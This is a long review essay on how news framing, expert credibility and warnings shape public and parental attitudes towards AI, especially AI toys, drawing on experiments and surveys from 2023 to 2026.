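Negative articles may change judgments more than positive ones for two reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. First, if the control group already averages 5 out of 7, a positive article can raise the average by at most two points, while a negative one can lower it by up to four. Second, the articles may differ in strength. Researchers can match them for length and layout, but they have no unit for measuring how positive or negative the content is, so 400 words of praise may be weaker than 400 words of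 criticism.

The asymmetry also doesn't appear in every experiment. Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences moved support by 0.09 in each direction. The German experiments can't show whether the asymmetry exists, because neither research team included people who had read no framed article. When readers of a progress article trust AI more than readers of a risk article, the first article may have raised trust, the second may have lowered it, or both. The idea that warnings about AI outweigh reassurance is plausible and fits a good deal of research on other subjects, but among these experiments only Palm and colleagues' really supports it.

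### Extinction and everyday harms

Some researchers worry that warnings about human extinction, such as the 2023 statement, distract people from harm that AI is already doing. If these researchers are right, a news report about extinction could make parents less concerned about a chatbot their child uses.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether news about AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about catastrophe, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

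The catastrophe headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they strengthened the belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points. People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

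In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. After correction for multiple tests, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no drop, so chance is the likelier explanation. But the paper's title is more definite than its data justify, and the University of Zurich's summary for the public, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, doesn't mention the drop. The researchers also measured only what individuals think, so the experiments can't show whether extinction stories take up newspaper space or legislators' time that chatbots would otherwise get.

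*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, extinction and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last. The three messages about children also differed least in how compelling people found them, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. They appealed to people without children too, and most of all to people aged 65 and over.

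The test only ranks messages against one another. Someone who found all four messages in a set alarming still had to call one of them the least compelling. The researchers did not include a control group that received no message or measure opinion before and after, so they can't show that any message changed anyone's mind or led anyone to sign a petition. They still present the results as "experimental validation" of their strategy.

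They also have a stake in the answer, because they work for campaign and policy groups (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations) and want public pressure for stricter rules on AI. This doesn't obviously bias the ranking, since they take the danger of extinction seriously and it came last. Their stake shows more clearly in their proposal to mobilise people through everyday worries, such as jobs and children, in order to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks in general. A parent who reads a campaigner's warning about children and chatbots may therefore be hearing from someone whose main worry is something else. The warning could still be right, but it helps to know why the campaigner chose that subject.

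### Repetition, time and opposing frames

In a one-shot framing experiment, participants read a single article about AI and then fill in a questionnaire. Lecheler and Keer, who study political communication, note that critics fault this design for ignoring how news framing builds up over time. Repetition could make the effects larger than a single exposure suggests. It could also make the next article matter less, because even people in the control group have already read dozens of stories about AI, and the experiment measures only the effect of one more.

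*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reviewed studies that questioned the same people again days or weeks later. Most of these studies found effects that outlasted the first exposure. How long the effects lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames, and researchers knew little about how long emotional or behavioural effects last. Bingaman and colleagues and both German teams measured opinion immediately after people had read the text, so their results don't show whether a warning about a toy seen in November would still influence a parent shopping in December, who may have forgotten it or seen five more like it.

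The broadest evidence comes from politics. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. They found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where people met opposing frames. Bingaman and colleagues' results are compatible with this. People who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence averaged 2.55, between the averages for those who read only one, though the differences were not statistically significant.

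Most stories about AI toys contain opposing frames because they include both a campaigner's warning and a company's reply. But the reply is usually short, so experiments that give each side equal space probably overstate how well it neutralises the warning.

Existing loyalties can also limit a frame's effect. *Framing Effects* summarises an experiment that Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Frames made voters hold more firmly to the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favoured. News stories may shape opinions about AI toys more easily, because the toys are not yet a party issue.

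People's prior opinions of AI can matter more than the frame. In Silva Luna and colleagues' first experiment, trust in AI was 0.76 higher for each additional point on an index of "AI competence". The index combines knowledge and use of AI with attitudes towards it, so the result is partly circular, because liking AI overlaps with trusting it. A high score did not make people less sensitive to framing. Someone who uses chatbots every day starts with a more favourable opinion of AI, but a news story seems to shift that opinion about as much as it shifts anyone else's.

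### What people mean by "AI"

Many of these experiments ask people about "AI", a term that covers talking toys, search engines and hypothetical machines that might end civilisation. Second Raven's newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes an October 2025 survey that asked 500 American adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked people what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical software or technology from the distant future.

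Respondents' answers differed even more according to whose benefit they had in mind. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or reduced privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven goes too far in concluding that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had given their verdict, and someone who already dislikes AI may cite job losses to justify that view. The conclusion also can't explain why polls disagree. When the polling company Ipsos asked the same question earlier that year, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed, a much less favourable result. But the survey does show that a change in people's opinion of "AI" may reflect a change in what the term brings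 to mind. An article about mass unemployment might lower someone's rating of AI by making them think of the economy instead of their phone, without changing their opinion of the phone.

Silva Luna and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people's opinions of AI in general can stay separate from their opinions of a particular bot. They gave 868 people an article about AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk, then had them chat with a bot about an unrelated subject, brain–computer interfaces. The article had no clear direct effect on how far people trusted the bot (coefficient 0.11, margin of error -0.11 to 0.32). The bot's design mattered more, at least for how close people felt to it. People reported a stronger sense of relationship, by 0.54 on a seven-point scale, when the bot was called Kai and had a human face and a warm manner than when it was called InfoBot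 and had a picture of a chip.

The researchers attribute the contrast with their first experiment mainly to the difference between reading about AI and talking to it, though they acknowledge that the articles and topics also differed. A simpler explanation is that people learn little about whether to trust InfoBot from a story about the labour market. Similarly, general alarm about AI may do little to change a parent's view of a particular toy the family already owns and likes.

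A story about the toy itself might have a much larger effect, because readers don't have to apply an opinion about one thing to another. Bingaman and colleagues point to research on nanotechnology suggesting that frames work better when they stress risks or benefits to individuals rather than society, and a warning about a toy describes a risk to individual children. Experiments can focus on a single kind of product. In *Artists or art thieves?*, for example, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed people tweets about AI image generators. But none of the experiments described here gave parents a news story about an AI toy and then asked them about that toy.

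## Whether it matters that the speaker is an expert

When a pediatrician warns about a talking toy bear, parents learn what the bear did and that a doctor finds it alarming, and either fact could change their minds. Researchers separate the two effects by keeping the message the same and changing only the person who delivers it. They call any difference in the audience's reaction a source effect.

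The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss ran the classic experiment at Yale in 1951. Students read articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some saw the submarine article credited to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 7% when it was not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments better than the source.

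Hovland's group treated credibility as a combination of perceived competence and perceived honesty. A toy company's engineer may know more about a toy's filters than anyone else, but parents may doubt that she would admit to a fault. They may trust a campaigner's motives but wonder whether he understands the software.

Surveys find that people rate scientists higher on competence than on honesty. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of American adults agreed that scientists are competent and 55% that they are trustworthy. Only 34% agreed that scientists share their values, which the center counts as a third part of credibility. A year earlier, 70% trusted scientists at least a moderate amount to act in the interest of people like them, compared with 49% for journalists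 and 30% for business leaders.

Credentials matter most to people who have little reason to examine the argument. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who would be affected by the exam were swayed mostly by the quality of the arguments, while those told it would start in ten years were swayed mostly by the speaker's expertise. A parent with an AI toy at home may therefore look closely at what an expert found when testing it, while other viewers rely on the expert's job title.

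### Scientist or journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested on 2,142 Americans whether the source of a claim about AI affects how people respond to it. Four groups read a paragraph about AI and the environment, and a control group read nothing. According to the positive paragraph, AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. According to the negative one, adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each paragraph had two nearly identical versions, one citing scientific research and the other a news article.

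The table shows how far each paragraph moved the average answer from the control group's. All the scales run from -100 to 100.

| Question | Control group's average | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | -29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | -4.2* | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | -6.3 |
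| I will use AI chatbots more in the next six months | 25.9 | -0.6* | -9.3 |
| I prefer a traditional thermostat to an AI-enabled one | 19.6 | -11.2 | -2.3* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Like Palm and colleagues' articles, both paragraphs changed beliefs about the environment far more than they changed support for regulation. The positive paragraph also made people more favourable to AI-enabled fridges and washing machines, while the negative one had no clear effect on attitudes to any of the four appliances in the survey.

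The cited source made almost no difference. The positive text raised beliefs by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and by 30.4 when it cited the news. This is surprising because, before the experiment, the control group had rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47.

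The one exception was that the positive text moved people towards an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more when it cited scientists than when it cited the news. But Brodeur and colleagues compared the messengers on 14 outcomes for both the positive and the negative text, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such differences in those 28 comparisons.

The scientific version of the negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points, which was statistically significant, while the news version raised it by 3.3, which was not. But the 4.3-point difference between the two versions is well within the margin of error, so these results don't show that scientists are better at increasing support for regulation.

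Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist's account with a journalist's report of scientists' findings, so their experiment doesn't show that expertise is irrelevant. The news versions contained the same precise figures and linked to press coverage of the research, so readers could easily guess that researchers had produced the numbers. No group read the same claims from a company, a campaigner or an unnamed source. The estimates of the change in beliefs also have margins of error of about seven points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of who was speaking.

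The result suggests that expert findings are almost as persuasive when a reporter relays them as when the expert presents them directly. Most people hear about tests of AI toys from reporters.

PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter* describes an experiment on other subjects that did include a version without a source. Reyes Cordova showed 1,054 American adults claims about immigration, taxes, genetically modified food and climate change. Some people saw a claim from a specialist such as an economist, some saw it from a "scientist", and some saw it with no source. The label made a difference, as the headline indicates. But an experiment on household heating, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, found that the content mattered and the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not. Source effects evidently vary with the subject and with how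 different the sources are, and Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed much more than a scientist and a reporter who has read the scientist's paper.

### From one AI product to another

Brodeur and colleagues also found signs that opinions about one AI product affect opinions about others. The positive text was about energy use in buildings and didn't mention chatbots, but people without a paid chatbot subscription still became more willing to buy one, by 8 points. The researchers conclude that consumers tend to group different technologies under the label "AI".

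This evidence is fairly weak. The average answer was still far on the unlikely side, at about -39 instead of -47, and the same text did not make people expect to use chatbots more. The negative text reduced expected chatbot use, but this was a direct effect because the text named ChatGPT as an example. It also lowered people's view of what AI will do for humanity by 10.5 points. Their views of its effect on their own life and work fell by less than 6 points each, and those drops were not significant without statistical adjustments for background and prior attitudes.

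Brodeur and colleagues summarize the appliance results as "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". In their chatbot results, however, the negative text reduced expected use and the positive text did not increase it. A simpler reading is that people responded most clearly about products close to what they had just read about. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, the purpose of a smart thermostat, and the negative text was about chatbots and search. If this reading is right, a warning about an AI toy would put parents off AI toys more than it would put them off ChatGPT.

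### Trust in AI scientists

Americans rate AI scientists lower than scientists in general, especially for trustworthiness. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a national panel's ratings of scientists on 13 items, scored from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists averaged 3.65 for competence, while scientists in general averaged 3.91. For trustworthiness, the averages were 2.97 and 3.56, a gap more than twice as large. The ratings of AI scientists had not improved since the previous year, although many more people had started using AI.

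Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor overall rating to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. AI scientists did get their lowest score on that item (2.33, where a low score means more concern), but scientists in general also scored badly (2.85). The gap of 0.52 is slightly smaller than the gaps for trustworthiness and for whether the research benefits the respondent personally. The figures therefore support a broader explanation, that people also doubt AI scientists' motives and don't expect to gain much from their work.

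Politics explains little of how people rate AI scientists. On the combined scale, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Kahan's finding that people call a scientist an expert when his position suits their values may therefore apply less to AI. People's choice of news outlets also mattered less. Together with ideology, it accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 38% for scientists in general.

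The term "AI scientist" could mean a university researcher or an employee of OpenAI, and people may trust the two very differently. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. The institute has an interest in showing that the public wants guidance from outside the industry, but its results fit the idea that many people who distrust AI scientists are thinking of those who work for companies.

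The University of Wisconsin–Madison has more recent figures on scientists in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) combined three surveys of 7,066 adults from September and October 2025. Just over half (51.1%) agreed at least somewhat that scientists generally act in the public's best interests, while 28% took neither side and 21% disagreed. Agreement was 68% among Democrats, 43% among independents and 35% among Republicans. When asked about bias, 55% thought that scientists judge solely on the facts, and 45% thought them as likely to be biased as anyone else.

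One of the three surveys was about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,519 people between 7 and 16 October 2025. Their report has no figures on trust in AI experts, but it covers trust in generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. Among respondents, 48.8% agreed that these systems can produce reliable content, and 28.9% agreed that they are designed to serve the public's best interest. People seem to doubt the motives behind AI more than its abilities, much as they do with AI scientists.

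None of these surveys asked about the people who most often warn about AI toys, such as child-safety campaigners, product testers and pediatricians. Distrust of AI scientists may hurt the credibility of a company specialist who says a toy is safe more than that of a pediatrician who says it isn't, but this is a guess from the pattern of the ratings.

### When experts agree

News stories often mention how many experts support a warning, as NPR did with the more than 150 experts and groups behind Fairplay's advisory. The gateway belief model explains how such numbers might persuade people. A message about expert agreement raises people's estimate of how many experts agree. This changes their own beliefs and feelings about the subject, which makes them more likely to support public action.

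Researchers developed the model for messages about climate change, such as the statement that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing it. *The gateway belief model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, supported each step. But in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that, although the message had changed what people thought scientists believe, those who had seen it did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

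Both findings can be true because the model relies on indirect effects. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of expert agreement by 20 percentage points, and people with estimates 20 points higher support action 0.2 points more on a seven-point scale. The indirect effect is then 0.2 points, even if average support is the same among people who saw the message and people who didn't. The message caused the rise in estimates, because people were randomly assigned to see it. But the 0.2-point difference in support comes from comparing people with different opinions. Someone who already supports action may assume that experts do too. If so, changing their estimate of expert agreement wouldn't change their support.

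*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), the main test of the model on AI, reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement, and higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these steps, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The abstract describes these increases as indirect, so Kahan's objection could apply here too.

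The experiments also found that the messages worked more through hope among people who thought scientists work together effectively, and more through beliefs about AI among those who doubted it. But all the messages were favourable to AI, so the experiments can't show how parents would respond to being told that most experts consider a product dangerous.

Telling people that experts agree may also change how they see the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, tested whether people who hear about the climate consensus also change how credible they think climate scientists are. If they do, the number of experts who agree affects people's opinions of both the claim and its source, and the two effects become hard to separate.

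Using such a message honestly also requires knowing how many experts agree. Experts disagree about the long-term dangers of AI. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out which arguments divide them.

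Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of child development researchers about AI toys. The signatures on Fairplay's advisory can't replace such a survey, because they don't show how many researchers declined to sign or were never asked. A parent who hears "more than 150 experts" could easily mistake a list of supporters for a consensus.

### When experts disagree or have a stake

Open disagreement seems to weaken an expert's warning more when the critic also has expertise in the subject. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three experiments with Australian students, an online sample and members of the Australian public. Participants read about a scientific claim and then about someone who disputed it. In all three experiments, they trusted the original expert more and found the claim more believable when the critic had no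 expertise in the subject. Whether the critic had a conflict of interest also mattered to the students. The samples were small (105, 110 and 105 people, divided among four versions of the article), so the experiments could easily have missed an effect of conflicts of interest in the other two groups.

Quoting one expert on each side can also hide how many experts are on each side. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had divided on various questions, and also gave some participants a comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which the economists largely agreed from questions on which they were split, even though they could see the numbers. Reporters writing about AI toys rarely have such numbers, so their readers may have only a quotation from each side to go on.

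Industry ties mainly affect perceived honesty. According to The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025*, people in Britain trust scientists who work for private companies even less than those who work for the government. The article draws on Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science* survey of 5,281 adults, conducted between February and July 2025. The article suggests that people expect the pursuit of profit to interfere with the science, which is plausible but only an interpretation.

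Experiments show that disclosing an industry tie can lower trust even among readers who can judge the evidence themselves. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that industry had paid for the trial, even if the trial was rigorous. Their caution is reasonable up to a point, because a sponsor can influence a study in ways that a summary doesn't show. But it also means that a careful safety study paid for by a toy company could persuade few people.

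A speaker who argues against their own interest can gain credibility. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was quite persuasive when he argued that prosecutors should have more power, and much less persuasive when he argued that they should have less. The toy maker Paul Clarke's call to regulate his own industry may impress parents for the same reason, even though his firm could benefit from regulation.

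None of this research appears to be about consumer AI. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which people see two experts disagree about a chatbot or an AI toy, or learn that an expert on such a product takes money from its maker. They could easily test both by adding a sentence to existing news stories or removing one.

### A self-selected audience

People can also hear an expert in person, for much longer than a news story allows. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at their own event, a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, then questioned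 him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's abstract gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but a median can jump by a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

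The study asked the same people twice, so it can show who changed their answers. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers probably changed their estimates more often because the arguments were new to them. But the groups are tiny, and the researchers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when some people may have realised how much they hadn't known.

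The study can't show what the public thinks or how most people would react to the same talk, because people who spend an evening on a book with that title are unusually interested in the danger. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll of voters in 2023 the figure was 70%, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates it was about 40%. A sceptical audience's views might have changed less, or they might have changed more because fewer people would have agreed at the start.

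The surveys also had no control group, so some of the change could come from people answering the same questions twice or giving the answer Soares seemed to want. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure to please him but not removed it. And since everyone heard the same speaker, the surveys can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of his standing as an author and head of an institute. That would have required a second audience that heard the same talk from someone with no credentials.

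## How expert warnings affect parents' decisions

A warning about an AI toy changes what happens at home only if a parent hears it, believes it, thinks it applies to their own child, knows what to do and then does it. Dennis Mileti and other researchers who study disaster warnings describe a similar sequence for floods and earthquakes. If 60% of the parents who reached each of the five steps got through it, only about 8% of all parents would act.

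### Where a warning can fail

The person who hears a warning isn't always the one who buys the toy. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, imagines a grandparent choosing a bear for a four-year-old. Even a shopper who has heard the warning may not recognise an AI toy. *AI During the Holiday*, a guide from the American consumer group Public Citizen, notes that some products are labelled "push-to-talk" or "voice activated" instead of "AI".

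Parents who believe a warning can still think that their own child is an exception. The psychologist Neil Weinstein found in 1980 that American students tended to rate their own chances of misfortune as lower than their classmates'. Parents of children who use AI often report no effect. In an August 2024 Common Sense Media survey of 1,578 parents of children aged 8 or younger, 61% said that AI had made no difference to their child's critical thinking and 60% said the same about well-being, according to Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025). Many may be right, but a slow effect on a child's development would be hard to notice at home.

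Parents may also get conflicting instructions. Common Sense Media's age-based advice rules out AI toys for five-year-olds, but the Education Week article *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) gave the age groups as "under 5" and "between the ages of 6 and 13". Parents who read only the article would have found no advice for a five-year-old.

A child who wants the toy may also influence the parents' decision. In May, the polling company Morning Consult (2026) surveyed 1,018 American parents of children aged 12 and under. Children aged 4 to 6 were the most likely to ask for something every day, and those aged 7 to 9 were more persistent. Supervision also takes effort, and many parents never start. In January 2024, the head of Snap told the US Senate that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's parental tools. The app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States.

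### Fear without a workable response

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages change some people's behaviour and not others'. According to the model, people first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If either seems low, they ignore the message.

If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and judge whether they can do anything about it. This depends on whether they believe the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they believe they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are confident of both try to control the danger, while those who doubt either one try to control their fear instead, by denying the problem, avoiding the subject or getting annoyed with whoever raised it.

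A father who reads that a talking toy bear like his daughter's told testers where to find knives will probably return it if he thinks she might ask about knives and the bear is easy to return. If she can't sleep without it, he may dismiss the warning as ridiculous.

The model is popular in health campaigns, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lucy Popova reviewed the research in 2012 and found no clear support for the model's specific predictions. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues analysed a few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, and found that threats changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, which had more than 27,000 participants in total. They found that frightening messages had a modest effect on average, and a larger one when they also told people what they could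 do. They found no situation in which fear clearly backfired.

A warning about AI toys will therefore probably work better if it tells parents something practical they can do. It is much less certain that a warning without such advice drives parents into denial. Most of the research is also about health messages, whose readers are usually the people at risk, so it may not apply as well to parents reading about risks to their children.

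### Two kinds of advice

In late 2026, experts mainly advised parents either not to buy AI toys at all or to use AI with precautions.

Brookings, a think tank, advised leaving AI toys off the holiday list, as Fairplay had told families to do a year earlier. Brookings had already called for caution and guardrails in a commentary, where it said regulators, educators and industry were jointly responsible for protecting children. It sells no toys, and its donors have included Amazon and Google, so a financial bias would be more likely to weaken its advice than strengthen it.

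Pendley reached the same conclusion in Fortune by a different argument. A manufacturer can change a toy's software remotely, so a bear bought in November may behave differently by February without anyone in the house knowing. FoloToy made Kumma safer this way, but an update could also make a safe toy dangerous. She wants manufacturers to pay for a new safety evaluation whenever they switch AI providers, add conversational features or change the filters.

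She is a trial lawyer who works on children's digital safety, and new legal duties for toy makers could bring lawyers like her more cases. Her point about updates is still sound, and it weakens both reassurances and warnings, because a toy that passed or failed a test last month might get the opposite result today.

In October, PBS News offered experts' tips for parents of young children. It featured the researcher Lauren Girouard, who also wrote *Children's Trust in Technology* (Joan Ganz Cooney Center, 2026) with the University of Michigan psychologist Susan Gelman. According to the article, by age 7 children say they prefer smart devices to parents, teachers and friends as a source of facts. That preference could help children learn from a reliable device, but it could also lead them to believe an unreliable one.

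Neither publisher is completely independent. The Cooney Center belongs to Sesame Workshop, which makes children's programmes, and PBS Kids has worked with the Harvard researcher Ying Xu on AI versions of its shows. Toy makers also have a reason to prefer advice on careful use, because parents who follow it can still buy the toys. Curio told CapRadio (2026) that it supports clearer industry standards on parental control and independent evaluation.

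Some precautions are much more practical than others. In WYSU (2025), Xu suggested that parent and child type the child's question into a chatbot together, discuss what seems wrong with the answer and check it elsewhere. KSL told shoppers to find out whether a toy stores audio, photos or video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published advice that parents of young children should stay involved in every AI interaction and preferably screen the output first. Parents can screen a story or picture they generate on a phone, but not the replies of a toy bear that answers aloud within seconds.

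In Witte's terms, "do not buy" is good advice for a family without an AI toy because it keeps the toy out of the house and requires no skill to follow. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action. But the advice comes too late for parents whose child has slept with the bear for six months. Pendley recognises this, and wants online marketplaces to use their purchase records to contact buyers if credible evidence of a significant risk emerges. A notice with a refund would give those parents an action they could take.

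Precautions are more useful to families who already own a toy, but parents have to keep repeating them. Precautions may also not work well. A parent in the room can end a conversation after a disturbing answer, but the child has already heard it. Some parents may take a list of precautions as a sign that experts approve of the product. No published experiment seems to have compared what parents do after receiving each kind of advice.

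### What parents tell pollsters

*AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026), published by Common Sense Media, is the most detailed survey of parents' views on AI toys. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 American parents of children aged 8 and under online between 1 and 8 December 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Parents first read a definition that limited the questions to toys and devices designed for children and excluded "general-purpose voice assistants like Alexa or Siri".

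Nearly half of parents (49%) had bought an AI toy or device or were considering one, while 43% neither owned one nor intended to buy one. News stories often repeat the 49% figure, which combines owners with parents who were still considering a purchase. Among parents of children aged 5 to 8, 19% owned one, compared with 12% of parents of younger children. That suggests about 15% ownership overall, so most of the 49% were only considering one.

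Parents were worried as well as interested. In the same poll, 83% were at least moderately concerned about toys collecting personal information, and 80% about cybersecurity (Common Sense Media, 2026). Nearly three in four feared that a toy might tell their child something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe. Since 49% of parents were owners or possible buyers, at least 32% must have been in that group and also concerned about personal information, because 83% and 49% add up to 132%.

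These parents may still be consistent, since someone considering a toy may decide against it or think its benefits outweigh the loss of privacy. People also tend to say they are concerned when a pollster names a specific danger, and the group that paid for the survey campaigns against these toys. The poll took place a few weeks after the PIRG and Fairplay warnings of 2025, but without a comparable poll from before them, it can't show whether the warnings raised concern or discouraged anyone from buying.

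Parents' answers also varied widely by group. Robb and Mann found that 78% of Black parents had bought or were considering an AI toy, compared with 61% of Hispanic parents and 36% of White parents. Only 19% of all parents liked the idea of a toy as a companion for their child, but 48% of those whose children used AI toys every day did. Familiarity may make parents more comfortable with the idea, or parents who already want a companion for their child may be more likely to buy the toys and encourage daily use.

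Newswav's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* reports a British poll in which 50% of children aged 16 and under had been given at least one AI toy or learning device. The poll counted smart tablets, and the 50% figure depends heavily on this definition. The British Standards Institution, which ran the poll, sells product testing and certification, so it stands to gain if parents want safer products. Three-quarters of the parents worried that connected AI toys could expose children to unwanted content or put their data at risk, and 47% thought their child would be better off growing up without AI.

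Parents also seem to underestimate how much older children use chatbots. In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents said their teenager did. About 12% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 18% of the parents were comfortable with this. These figures don't show whether those teenagers' parents were among the 18%.

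Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day, but more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. Some may have forgotten a conversation that their parents remember. Pollsters can't easily ask the same questions of three-year-olds who play with AI toys, so almost all the survey evidence on these toys comes from parents.

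### What parents do

There is no good evidence on whether warnings have changed parents' behaviour. There seem to be no public figures on how many people returned an AI toy, deleted a companion app or turned on parental controls after a major news story. For AI toys, researchers have only what parents say they own or intend to buy. Brodeur and colleagues' results on fridges and thermostats were also based on stated preferences.

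General toy sales figures don't help much in judging whether expert warnings changed what parents bought. Hill (2026), in *U.S. Toy Sales Climb 20% Through September 2026, Circana Reports*, attributes the industry's growth to collectibles, trading cards, licensed products and adult buyers. Sales of AI toys could have doubled or halved without much effect on the industry total, and the figures end before the warnings of late 2026. Even a fall in AI toy sales that December would be hard to interpret, because retailers removed many of the toys, so parents couldn't buy them whatever they thought of the warnings.

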